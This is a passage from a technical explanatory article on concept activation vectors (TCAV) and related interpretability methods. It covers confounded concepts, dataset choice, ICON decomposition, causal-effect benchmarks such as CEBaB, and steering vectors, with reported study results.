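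With the "absent" reference images, however, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. Regular vascular structures, for example, had a similarity of 0.11 with irregular ones and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two concepts share a reference set. A shared reference can produce this similarity by itself. If m₁, m₂ and m_r are perpendicular and equally long, then m₁ − m_r and m₂ − m_r have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though m₁ and m₂ have a similarity of zero. Both CAVs may therefore mostly represent the presence of vascular structures. The team concludes that neither set of medical CAVs gives meaningful scores, since one classifies poorly and the other doesn't seem to represent the right concepts.

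The CAVs for the shortcuts were better, but the one for "dark borders" had large spatial norms only at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifiers more accurate and made more of the scores significant, but the norms stayed lopsided. The team found weak evidence that the network responds to dark corners and no clear answer on whether it responds to rulers.

They advise analysts to check accuracy and significance, and also to compute CAVs at several layers, compare the CAVs of related concepts and map the spatial norms. They reviewed papers that use CAVs in computer vision and medical imaging and found that almost none had taken these additional steps, and the exceptions had only used more than one layer.

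### The choice of example dataset

Most analysts take their examples from whatever collection has labels for the right concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of collection matters. They used two labelled collections of photographs, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103), to explain the same ResNet-18, which recognises 365 kinds of scene.

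They trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection. Both sets of CAVs recognised the concepts well. The average AUC, which is the chance that a picture with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, was 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. Here are some of them:

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity |
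|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 97% | 93% | 0.27 |
| Box | 83% | 80% | 0.09 |
| Pole | 89% | 79% | 0.06 |
| Bag | 79% | 75% | 0.01 |
| Rock | 93% | 83% | −0.02 |

If the gradient pointed in a random direction, sensitivities along two vectors with a similarity of 0.08 would have the same sign only 52% of the time. Real gradients are not random, so TCAV scores may agree more often than that. Some of the difference between the vectors may come from the classifiers rather than the picture collections, since classifier weights can vary a lot between samples of the same pictures.

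Results also differed between the collections under two other methods. Ramaswamy and colleagues used concept labels to predict the network's answers. For a hockey arena, the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection, which labels single units, gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the collection. One unit was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

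Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers advise choosing examples whose distribution resembles the network's training data. This keeps the activations within the range found in training, but it can reproduce the correlations in that data. If the training pictures of striped animals nearly always show grass, examples with the same distribution will too.

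Another warning sign they found is that linear classifiers recognised many concepts less well than the network recognised the classes those concepts were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". The network seems unlikely to detect a screen door first and then infer the bathroom from it. A CAV for "toilet" might easily represent bathrooms instead, since nearly every toilet in the examples is in a bathroom.

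This dependence on examples also leaves room for abuse: as Schnoor and colleagues warn, people can manipulate TCAV scores deliberately.

### Confounding by species

Bird photographs provide a case in which the likely confounder is known. Black wings are common in some species and rare in others, so a CAV for "black wings" may partly point towards those species. Suppose half of the pictures show crows and half show gulls, and that 90% of the crows and 10% of the gulls have black wings. If black wings add the same vector d to the activation in both species, the difference of means over all the pictures is

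d + (0.9 − 0.1)(m_crow − m_gull),

where m_crow and m_gull are the average activations of birds without black wings. The second term has the same source as the 0.7 in the grass example, and it doesn't shrink as the number of pictures grows.

In their experiment on birds, Schnoor and colleagues computed one reference direction from all the pictures and another balanced by species. For the balanced direction, they took the difference between birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaged these differences with equal weight, which removes the second term. The share of a class's pictures with a positive sensitivity sometimes differed considerably between the two directions.

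α-TCAV, their smoothed version of the score, does not correct for this. It gives less weight to sensitivities that could be noise, but a confounded CAV can have large, stable sensitivities. When the team used the balanced direction as the target, the error of some smoothed class scores even rose slightly as they added pictures. The CAVs became more precise, but they were converging on the pooled direction, and the systematic difference between the two directions became easier to see.

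### Scoring concepts together

A CAV uses the labels of one concept, so it has no way to divide credit between stripes and grass. ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues introduced in August 2026, takes the labels of many concepts at once. ICON stands for "independent canonical concept". The method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains beyond the others:

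1. Run labelled pictures that the network was not trained on through the network, and record the activations. List all the concepts, and add the outcome that the network is meant to predict.
2. Find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that have the largest possible covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Subtract what these sums account for and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
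4. For each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Add them in that order to a regression that predicts the weighted sum of activations. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the concepts before it did not explain.
5. Add up each concept's credit and express it as a share of the layer's total variance.

The shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 1 at every layer. A concept's share may be high in early layers, which encode much of the picture, but fall to zero by the logit. The analyst takes this as a sign that the network encodes the concept but doesn't use it.

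In the grass example, the correlation between stripes and grass is 0.70 if the two sets are equally large. If we apply ICON to the logit with only these two concepts, grass has the larger weight, comes first and explains all of the variance, so it correctly gets a share of 1 and stripes get 0. If grass is not labelled, however, stripes get 0.70² = 0.49 and the remainder is 0.51. The large remainder indicates that something is missing, but ICON still attributes almost half of the variance to stripes, even though the logit does not depend on them.

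Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small artificial images, where they could change one concept at a time to find its true share of each layer's variance. Of 100 possible concepts, only 15 affected the images, and some of the others were correlated with those 15. The team trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They scored each method's error from 0 to 1, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares it estimated and the true ones.

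| Layer | ICON's error | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's score for the irrelevant concept grew 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's grew by at most 20%. With all 100 concepts on the list, ICON's error at the last hidden layer was still about 0.20, compared with 0.40 to 0.85 for the other methods.

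The test favours ICON over probes and CAVs because the true values are shares of variance, which probes and CAVs are not designed to estimate. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that differences in scale account for part of the error. The comparison with four standard statistical measures of explained variance is fairer, and ICON also beat those measures in the hidden layers.

### Skin images and brain scans

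The skin-cancer experiment in which probes and CAVs gave false alarms about a microscope-lens mark also tested whether ICON detects a learned shortcut. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks with the mark on 0 to 90% of the melanoma images. Across these networks, ICON's score for the mark at the logits, as a share of the total for all 18 listed variables, rose from about 0 to 43%. For the network trained without the mark, it stayed below 1% in the last two layers, however often the mark coincided with melanoma in the audit images.

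They then added a timestamp to images with the mark and audited a network that had learned to use the mark but had never seen a timestamp. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The difference-of-means score was about 9%, and the classifier-based score ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets. An equal split among 18 variables would give each 5.6%. These percentages leave out the unexplained variance, which was about 80% or more of the total in every hidden layer, so the listed concepts describe only a small part of what those layers encode.

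In a network that uses brain scans to tell binge drinkers from people who say they never binge, ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. A linear probe also gave high scores to the outcome itself and to several health measures. The network's accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and fell to 53% when it was retrained on a sample in which sex was unrelated to binge drinking. The retraining result is the most convincing evidence for ICON on real data because it does not depend on any concept score.

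A second network estimated people's age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's output to actual age and under 1% to all the other listed concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe's top concept after age was employment status, followed by sex. For each of six concepts, Rane and colleagues selected people among whom the concept was no longer correlated with age. The network's error did not change significantly for any of the six. Another statistical test checks whether the output depends on a concept once age and the other concepts are known. It was significant for three of eight concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. Like ICON, this test adjusts for the other concepts, so some agreement is expected.

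ICON is biased toward variables with larger weights. When two variables share variance, it assigns all of the shared part to the one with the larger weight. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, but it can hide a real shortcut. If a scanner setting is closely related to age and the network uses both, ICON may attribute most of their effect to age. ICON also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. It doesn't use a gradient and its result has no sign, so it can't replace the directional derivative for an analyst who wants to know whether a concept raises or lowers a score.

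### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to match the example sets so that grass appears in the same share of striped and reference pictures. The difference of means then becomes (1, 0). An analyst who has labelled the grass can also compute the difference separately for pictures with and without it, then average the two, as in the species-balanced direction for birds.

Matching makes the CAV noisier. If each set has 50 pictures, only 10 striped pictures lack grass and only 5 reference pictures show grass. Matching gives the averages of these small groups the same weight as those of the large ones, so the variance of the CAV is about 2.2 times as large as without matching. The extra noise is worth accepting because collecting more pictures can reduce it, but can't remove a confounder.

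Matching also works only for confounders that someone has identified and labelled, and it may be impossible if two concepts always occur together. For the Elements network trained on images where red appeared only on triangles, an analyst could draw red squares, but the network's activations for these unfamiliar images may not show how it represents red in ordinary ones.

Another approach, from Erogullari and colleagues, is to make the CAVs of correlated concepts orthogonal. Rane and colleagues describe an example from that work, which used celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The CAVs for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and moving a generative model's activations towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

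In the grass example, the CAV for grass is also confounded, because 89% of the pictures with grass are striped, against 18% of those without, so it is (0.71, 1) before scaling. If we subtract from the stripes CAV its component along this vector, the result is (0.82, −0.58) after scaling. The sensitivity to stripes changes from 0.57 to −0.58 and the TCAV score from 1 to 0, so the correction replaces one error with the opposite error. Rotating both CAVs by equal amounts until they are perpendicular works much better, giving almost exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). But this succeeds only because the two CAVs are about equally confounded and the layer represents stripes and grass in perpendicular directions. If a network represents two concepts in overlapping directions, making their CAVs perpendicular misrepresents the network.

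In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman use the class label as an instrument, a third variable that economists use to remove the influence of a confounder they cannot observe. They first predict the concept from the class label and then substitute that prediction for the original concept label. Differences in grass among pictures of the same class no longer affect the result. This method needs no labels for grass, but it assumes that the confounder is unrelated to the class. If the zebras stand on grass and the horses are in stables, the predicted concept is still confounded with grass.

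## Comparing concept scores with the effect of changing the concept

If painting stripes on a photographed horse raises the picture's zebra score, the network responds to stripes. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call the average of such changes the causal concept effect:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here E is the average over inputs, f(x) is the class probability, and do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the input while leaving the other concepts as they are. Without "do", the formula would only compare pictures that show the concept with pictures that don't. Suppose most pictures of bicycles also show cars, but a network recognises bicycles without using the cars. Pictures with cars get higher bicycle scores on average, but erasing the cars would leave those scores unchanged, so the causal effect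 of cars is zero.

Been Kim is also an author of this paper, which argues that TCAV often mistakes such correlations for effects.

### When a derivative predicts the effect

Let x′ be the input x with the concept added, and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x) be the resulting change in a layer's activation. The logit changes by h(a + Δ) − h(a). If Δ is small,

h(a + Δ) − h(a) ≈ ∇h(a) · Δ = ‖Δ‖ × (∇h(a) · u),

where u is Δ scaled to length one. The conceptual sensitivity is ∇h(a) · v, so it predicts the sign of the effect if v points the same way as u and h is nearly linear over the whole of Δ. It can't give the size of the effect, because the analyst doesn't know ‖Δ‖ without an edited input.

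A real edit changes the activations by a finite amount, and the slope can change over that range. For example, if the logit depends on a single activation a through h(a) = a − a², the slope at a = 0 is 1, but raising a from 0 to 2 lowers the logit by 2.

The CAV can also partly represent another concept. For example, a CAV for stripes may point partly towards grass. Painting stripes on a horse doesn't add grass, so u and v differ.

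A step along v may also lead to activations that no input produces. Suppose a layer represents a concept twice, so that a₁ = a₂ for every real input, and the logit is 3a₁ − 2a₂. Raising the concept by one unit raises both activations by one, so the logit rises by 1. But either activation is enough to identify the concept, so a lasso classifier might use only the second and give the CAV (0, 1). The sensitivity is then −2, which is the network's response to raising a₂ while a₁ stays fixed, a change that no real input produces. The difference of means, (0.71, 0.71) after scaling, gives the correct sign.

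### Bars, rooms and hair colour

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV scores with the true effects of changing a concept, using images they could edit exactly. One dataset contained red or green bars, and the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The other showed bathrooms and showers, with an object pasted into some of the pictures. The team varied how often the concept (the color or the pasted object) appeared in each class to produce networks that relied on it to different degrees. In the table, "difference in averages" is the CaCE formula without the "do" operator.

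| Images | Share showing the concept, by class | True effect | Difference in averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars (red) | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars (red) | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars (red) | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms (object) | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms (object) | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms (object) | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

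They conclude that TCAV overestimates the concepts' importance, but comparing the sizes is unfair because the neutral value is 0 for a causal effect and 0.5 for a TCAV score. If we compare only the order, TCAV does well, because within each collection a larger true effect never came with a lower score.

The first row is a real failure, because colour had no effect on the network's output but still scored 0.76. In another network, trained with 90% of horizontal bars red and 90% of vertical bars green, colour again had no effect, and its TCAV score was 1. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and class. The sign count may also contribute, since colour had significant scores in the bar network of *Best of both worlds* too, where colour and class were not correlated in the training images.

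Most images are harder to edit. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images, to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. On the rooms, the estimates from these pairs were within about 0.06 of the true effects. A second version, which starts from a given picture and generates the altered one, was less accurate. For the bars, it estimated an effect of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

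The generator learns from the same pictures as the classifier, in which concepts are correlated, so it may add a car when it is supposed to add a bicycle. The team suggests checking it with a concept that must have a large effect, such as the class itself, and a random label that should have none. On coloured digits, the estimated effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 for the first and 0.003 for the second. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the estimates for other concepts are right.

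### Restaurant reviews

Text is easier to edit, because a person can rewrite a review to change one opinion. *CEBaB* uses such edits to compare explanation methods. Its team started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to edit them so that the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, negative or unmentioned. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers checked each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

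The edits are not perfectly precise. When two workers made the same change to the same review, the overall ratings of the two edited versions usually differed by at most one star.

The team then trained language models to predict the overall rating, from one to five stars. In BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. The same change in service raised it by 1.42 stars, in ambiance by 1.27 and in noise by 0.75.

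Each explanation method had to predict the effect of individual edits without seeing the edited text. Let e be the true effect, which is a list of five changes in probability, one for each star rating, and let p be the method's prediction. The benchmark measures three errors:

- the error in direction, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between e and p
- the error in size, the absolute difference between ‖e‖ and ‖p‖
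- the overall distance, ‖e − p‖

TCAV's prediction was the raw derivative of each of the five outputs along the CAV, passed through tanh. These are the average errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction | Size | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from a similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Difference in averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
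| Linear erasure (INLP) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Model retrained to forget the concept (CausaLM) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The method in the first row was meant as a simple baseline. It looks for another review with the opinions the edited text would have, and subtracts the network's output for the original from its output for that review. It had the lowest error in the size of the effect and came close to the best in its direction. TCAV did no better than a random prediction in direction and came last in size, but ranked in the middle on overall distance.

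TCAV's error in direction was between 0.99 and 1.02 in all 12 combinations of network and number of classes that the team tested, and the way they trained the CAVs explains why. They trained the food CAV to separate reviews that mention the food, favourably or not, from reviews that don't, so it points towards "mentions the food". When a review leaves the food out, adding praise raises BERT's rating by 0.82 stars on average and adding a complaint lowers it by 1.00, but TCAV makes the same prediction for both edits. If the two effects were exact opposites, the errors in direction would be 1 − c and 1 + c, where c is the cosine between the predicted and actual effects of the first edit, and they would average 1 whatever the network had learned.

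The middling overall distance isn't good evidence for TCAV either. A method that always predicted no effect would have an overall distance equal to its error in size, since both would be ‖e‖. TCAV's overall distance and error in size are almost equal (0.82 and 0.78), so its predictions must have been far too small. This also explains why TCAV did relatively well on size when the networks had only two classes, because most effects were then small and predictions near zero were close to correct.

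*CEBaB* acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the first three methods in the table are given the change the worker made and TCAV isn't. INLP isn't given the change either, but it did best on direction. It removes from the activation the directions that predict a concept, so it lowers the rating if the opinion was good and raises it if the opinion was bad. The activations evidently contain the information that TCAV lacked. A fairer test of the derivative would use a CAV pointing from bad food to good food and reverse it when the edit goes from good to bad.

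*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) later improved on plain erasure by setting the erased concept to a chosen value. This reduced only the errors that involve size when it used INLP's directions, and only the error in direction when it used those from LEACE, a newer erasure method.

### A finite step along the vector

The fixed step that Pfau and colleagues use in place of the derivative is another way to estimate the effect of a change. If p is the class probability as a function of the activation and α is the length of the step, their score for one picture is

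p(a + αv) − p(a), with α = 10.

This accounts for curvature in the later layers. It doesn't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction, and a long step can take the activation further from anything a real input would produce.

One experiment tested the scores against real edits. The contrast of cancerous tissue was raised in the training images so that a network could use contrast as a shortcut. An image's true sensitivity was the change in the network's prediction after a 3% change in contrast. The table shows how often each method correctly ordered two images by true sensitivity. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

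| Layer | Finite step | TCAV's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest tested | 92% | 45% |
| Second | 89% | 68% |
| Third | 83% | 69% |
| Latest tested | 91% | 70% |

The main text reports only the first row, from which Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV's explanations of single pictures are no better than random. In the other three rows, which are in an appendix, the finite step is still clearly better than TCAV, but TCAV is better than random.

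They attribute the difference to curvature, but the results in the appendix again suggest another explanation. With a step of 0.1, small enough to approximate a derivative, their method still ordered 81% of pairs correctly at the earliest layer. The average change in probability was 0.00002 for a step of 0.1, 0.0002 for 1 and 0.002 for 10, so on average the network was nearly linear over that range.

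The use of probabilities probably matters more. In a network with two classes, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit. If two pictures have the same logit slope but probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the first picture's probability therefore changes about 25 times as fast. If the true sensitivity is a change in probability, a score based on logits will rank such pictures badly. In one passage, Pfau and colleagues also describe TCAV's sensitivity as a cosine similarity, which would discard the length of the gradient as well. An analyst who wants to predict changes in probability could take the derivative of the probability and get much of the benefit without choosing a step length. A longer step did still help, as accuracy at that layer rose from 81% to 94% when α increased from 0.1 to 10.

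The second experiment used pictures of clothes with artificial textures. In the training set, T-shirts had spirals and the other shirts had zigzags. The finite step ordered 64% of pairs correctly and TCAV 53%. To explain why the finite step worked at only two of the layers, Pfau and colleagues measured how well a single direction could reproduce Δ, the difference between each picture's activation and that of its edited copy. A single direction reproduced 24 to 44% of the differences for textures and up to 84% for contrast. When an edit moves the activations of different pictures in different directions, no single CAV can predict its effect on all of them.

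*Why Fake?* (2026) still uses these scores to choose which concepts to add to or remove from the activations of deepfake detectors.

### Steering language models

Researchers who study language models take the same kind of finite step along v, which they call a steering vector and usually compute as a difference of means. *Line of Sight* (2025) takes this step to check that the model uses a direction and doesn't merely encode it.

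Some learned directions pass this test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered Qwen2-7B along a direction associated with correct answers. Moving from the most negative step to the most positive one changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points on 617 new questions, and neither random nor perpendicular directions had a significant effect. In all six models tested, the learned direction had at least 4 points more effect than the controls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random vectors of exactly the same length as the steering step, to rule out that any push into unfamiliar activations would have done the same. (Random directions are an easy comparison, as the shark results of Pfau and colleagues showed.)

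The effect of steering varies a lot between behaviours and inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of this variation to the same problem as with the textures. Steering had larger effects and pushed fewer inputs the wrong way when the activation differences of the individual training pairs had a high average cosine similarity to the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) looks at several measures of how well the two sets of activations separate, including this kind of similarity. In an artificial setting with known feature directions, the measures strongly tracked how close the recovered direction was to the true one. Someone who computes a CAV from matched pairs of examples can check how well the pairs' activation differences agree with very little extra computation.

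However, steering does not independently test what a CAV represents. If v points partly to grass, a step along v also adds grass, and the output may rise because of the grass. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) avoids this by editing the input instead. The same edits work for every detector, so the paper can directly compare the detectors' causal concept effects.

### Counterfactual texts from a known causal model

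When people edit a text to change a concept, their edits may not match the effects of a real change in that concept. A job applicant with a different education might also have had a different career, but a worker who edits the application will change only the line about education. Toker and colleagues therefore let a change spread through their causal model before an AI model rewrites the text. The effect they measure includes these further changes, which a derivative along a clean CAV for education would leave out.

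This changed the ranking of the best methods. According to Toker and colleagues, *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) had found that explanations based on edits by a language model beat those based on similar real texts on the restaurant reviews. On the new texts, the explanations based on similar real texts did better. Toker and colleagues suspect that language models had done well earlier because they edit the way people do.

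Toker and colleagues checked how often each method put two concepts in the right order of importance, using nine combinations of model and dataset. ConceptSHAP with TCAV's concept vectors again ranked last. It was right for 88 of 210 pairs (42%), which is worse than chance. The best method, which uses a model trained on the same task to find similar texts, was right for 87%. But ConceptSHAP uses no derivative, so this result provides little evidence about conceptual sensitivity. The study didn't test TCAV's own score.

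### Skin images with known targets

Rahman and colleagues tested this in image classifiers. They trained a diffusion model to generate skin images from the strengths of seven concepts that doctors use, such as pigmentation and visible blood vessels. Raising one concept's strength from 0 to 1 while keeping the same starting noise produces a series of images in which, ideally, only that concept changes.

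To check the methods, they trained 16 classifiers to detect one known concept each. They paired training images that differed in this concept but hardly at all in the other six, so that the classifier had little else to learn from. A method passed if it identified the right concept. The last column shows how well a method's rankings agreed between classifiers that differed only in random seed (1 would be perfect agreement).

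| Method | Targets found | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Regression on concept readings | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |
| TCAV, the team's version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum's default settings | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |

TCAV again does worse than the interventions, but it found the target in 11 of the 16 models, which is far better than expected from its results on the restaurant reviews. Four of its five failures were on the four vision transformers, and the other was on one of the 12 ResNets.

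Rahman and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the linear final layers of ResNet and EfficientNet, where every TCAV score is 0 or 1. Concepts tied at 1 can't be ranked. This explanation fits the Captum results, 96% of which were exactly 0 or 1, but it doesn't explain the failures in the transformers. Rahman and colleagues also note that difference-of-means CAVs might give different results.

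The regression, which predicts the logit of real images from another network's concept readings, did as well as the interventions without needing edited images. Correlated concepts can distort its results, but matching the training images had removed most of those correlations, so this test was easy for the regression.

The study also shows how such a test can go wrong. An earlier control was supposed to detect a bluish-white veil over the lesion. This feature is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images had a clear reading for it. The images chosen as "high" and "low" in veil differed much more in blood vessels than in veil. The generated images showed the classifier responding to vessels, which counted as a failure. TCAV passed only because its concept set came from the same faulty labels.

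The generated images are also flawed. Only four of the seven controls changed their own concept more than the other controls did. Pigmentation was one of the four, but raising it changed a separate network's reading for the veil more than its reading for pigmentation. The measured effect of pigmentation may therefore include an effect of the veil.

### The case for TCAV

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to test hypotheses about a whole class, for example that stripes matter for zebras, but most of these tests use it for other purposes. *CEBaB* tests how well methods estimate the effect of one edit on one prediction, and states that it did not evaluate how well they estimate average effects. The poor results there are good evidence against using the raw derivative to predict individual effects, but they do not test TCAV's original use.

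Some evidence supports TCAV at the level of classes. *Probing the Probes* computed the TCAV score of "dog" for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50. The scores were clearly higher for the dog breeds and mostly close to 0.5 for everything else. Dog is an easy concept and the scores depended heavily on the layer, but comparing one concept across many classes is a useful check that needs no edited images. The experiments of Goyal and colleagues also support using TCAV to roughly rank similar networks by how much they rely on one concept. De Santis and colleagues criticise TCAV for ignoring magnitude, but accept that it may show whether a network has learned to associate a concept with a class.

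TCAV needs some example pictures and a model with gradients, so it also works where the alternatives are expensive or impossible. At 25 cents an edit, the changes to the restaurant reviews cost about $3,200 before any checking, and those were short texts with four concepts. Editing photographs is harder. To measure the effect of gender on a classifier that recognizes doctors, an analyst would have to replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and pose. A generator could be trained to do this, but someone would have to check its errors too.

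An analyst can use TCAV to screen many concepts, then edit a few dozen inputs for the concepts that matter. Comparing the model's outputs before and after each edit shows the concept's effect directly. Each edit also gives Δ, the change in activations, and the cosine similarity between Δ and the CAV shows whether the CAV points in the direction of that change.
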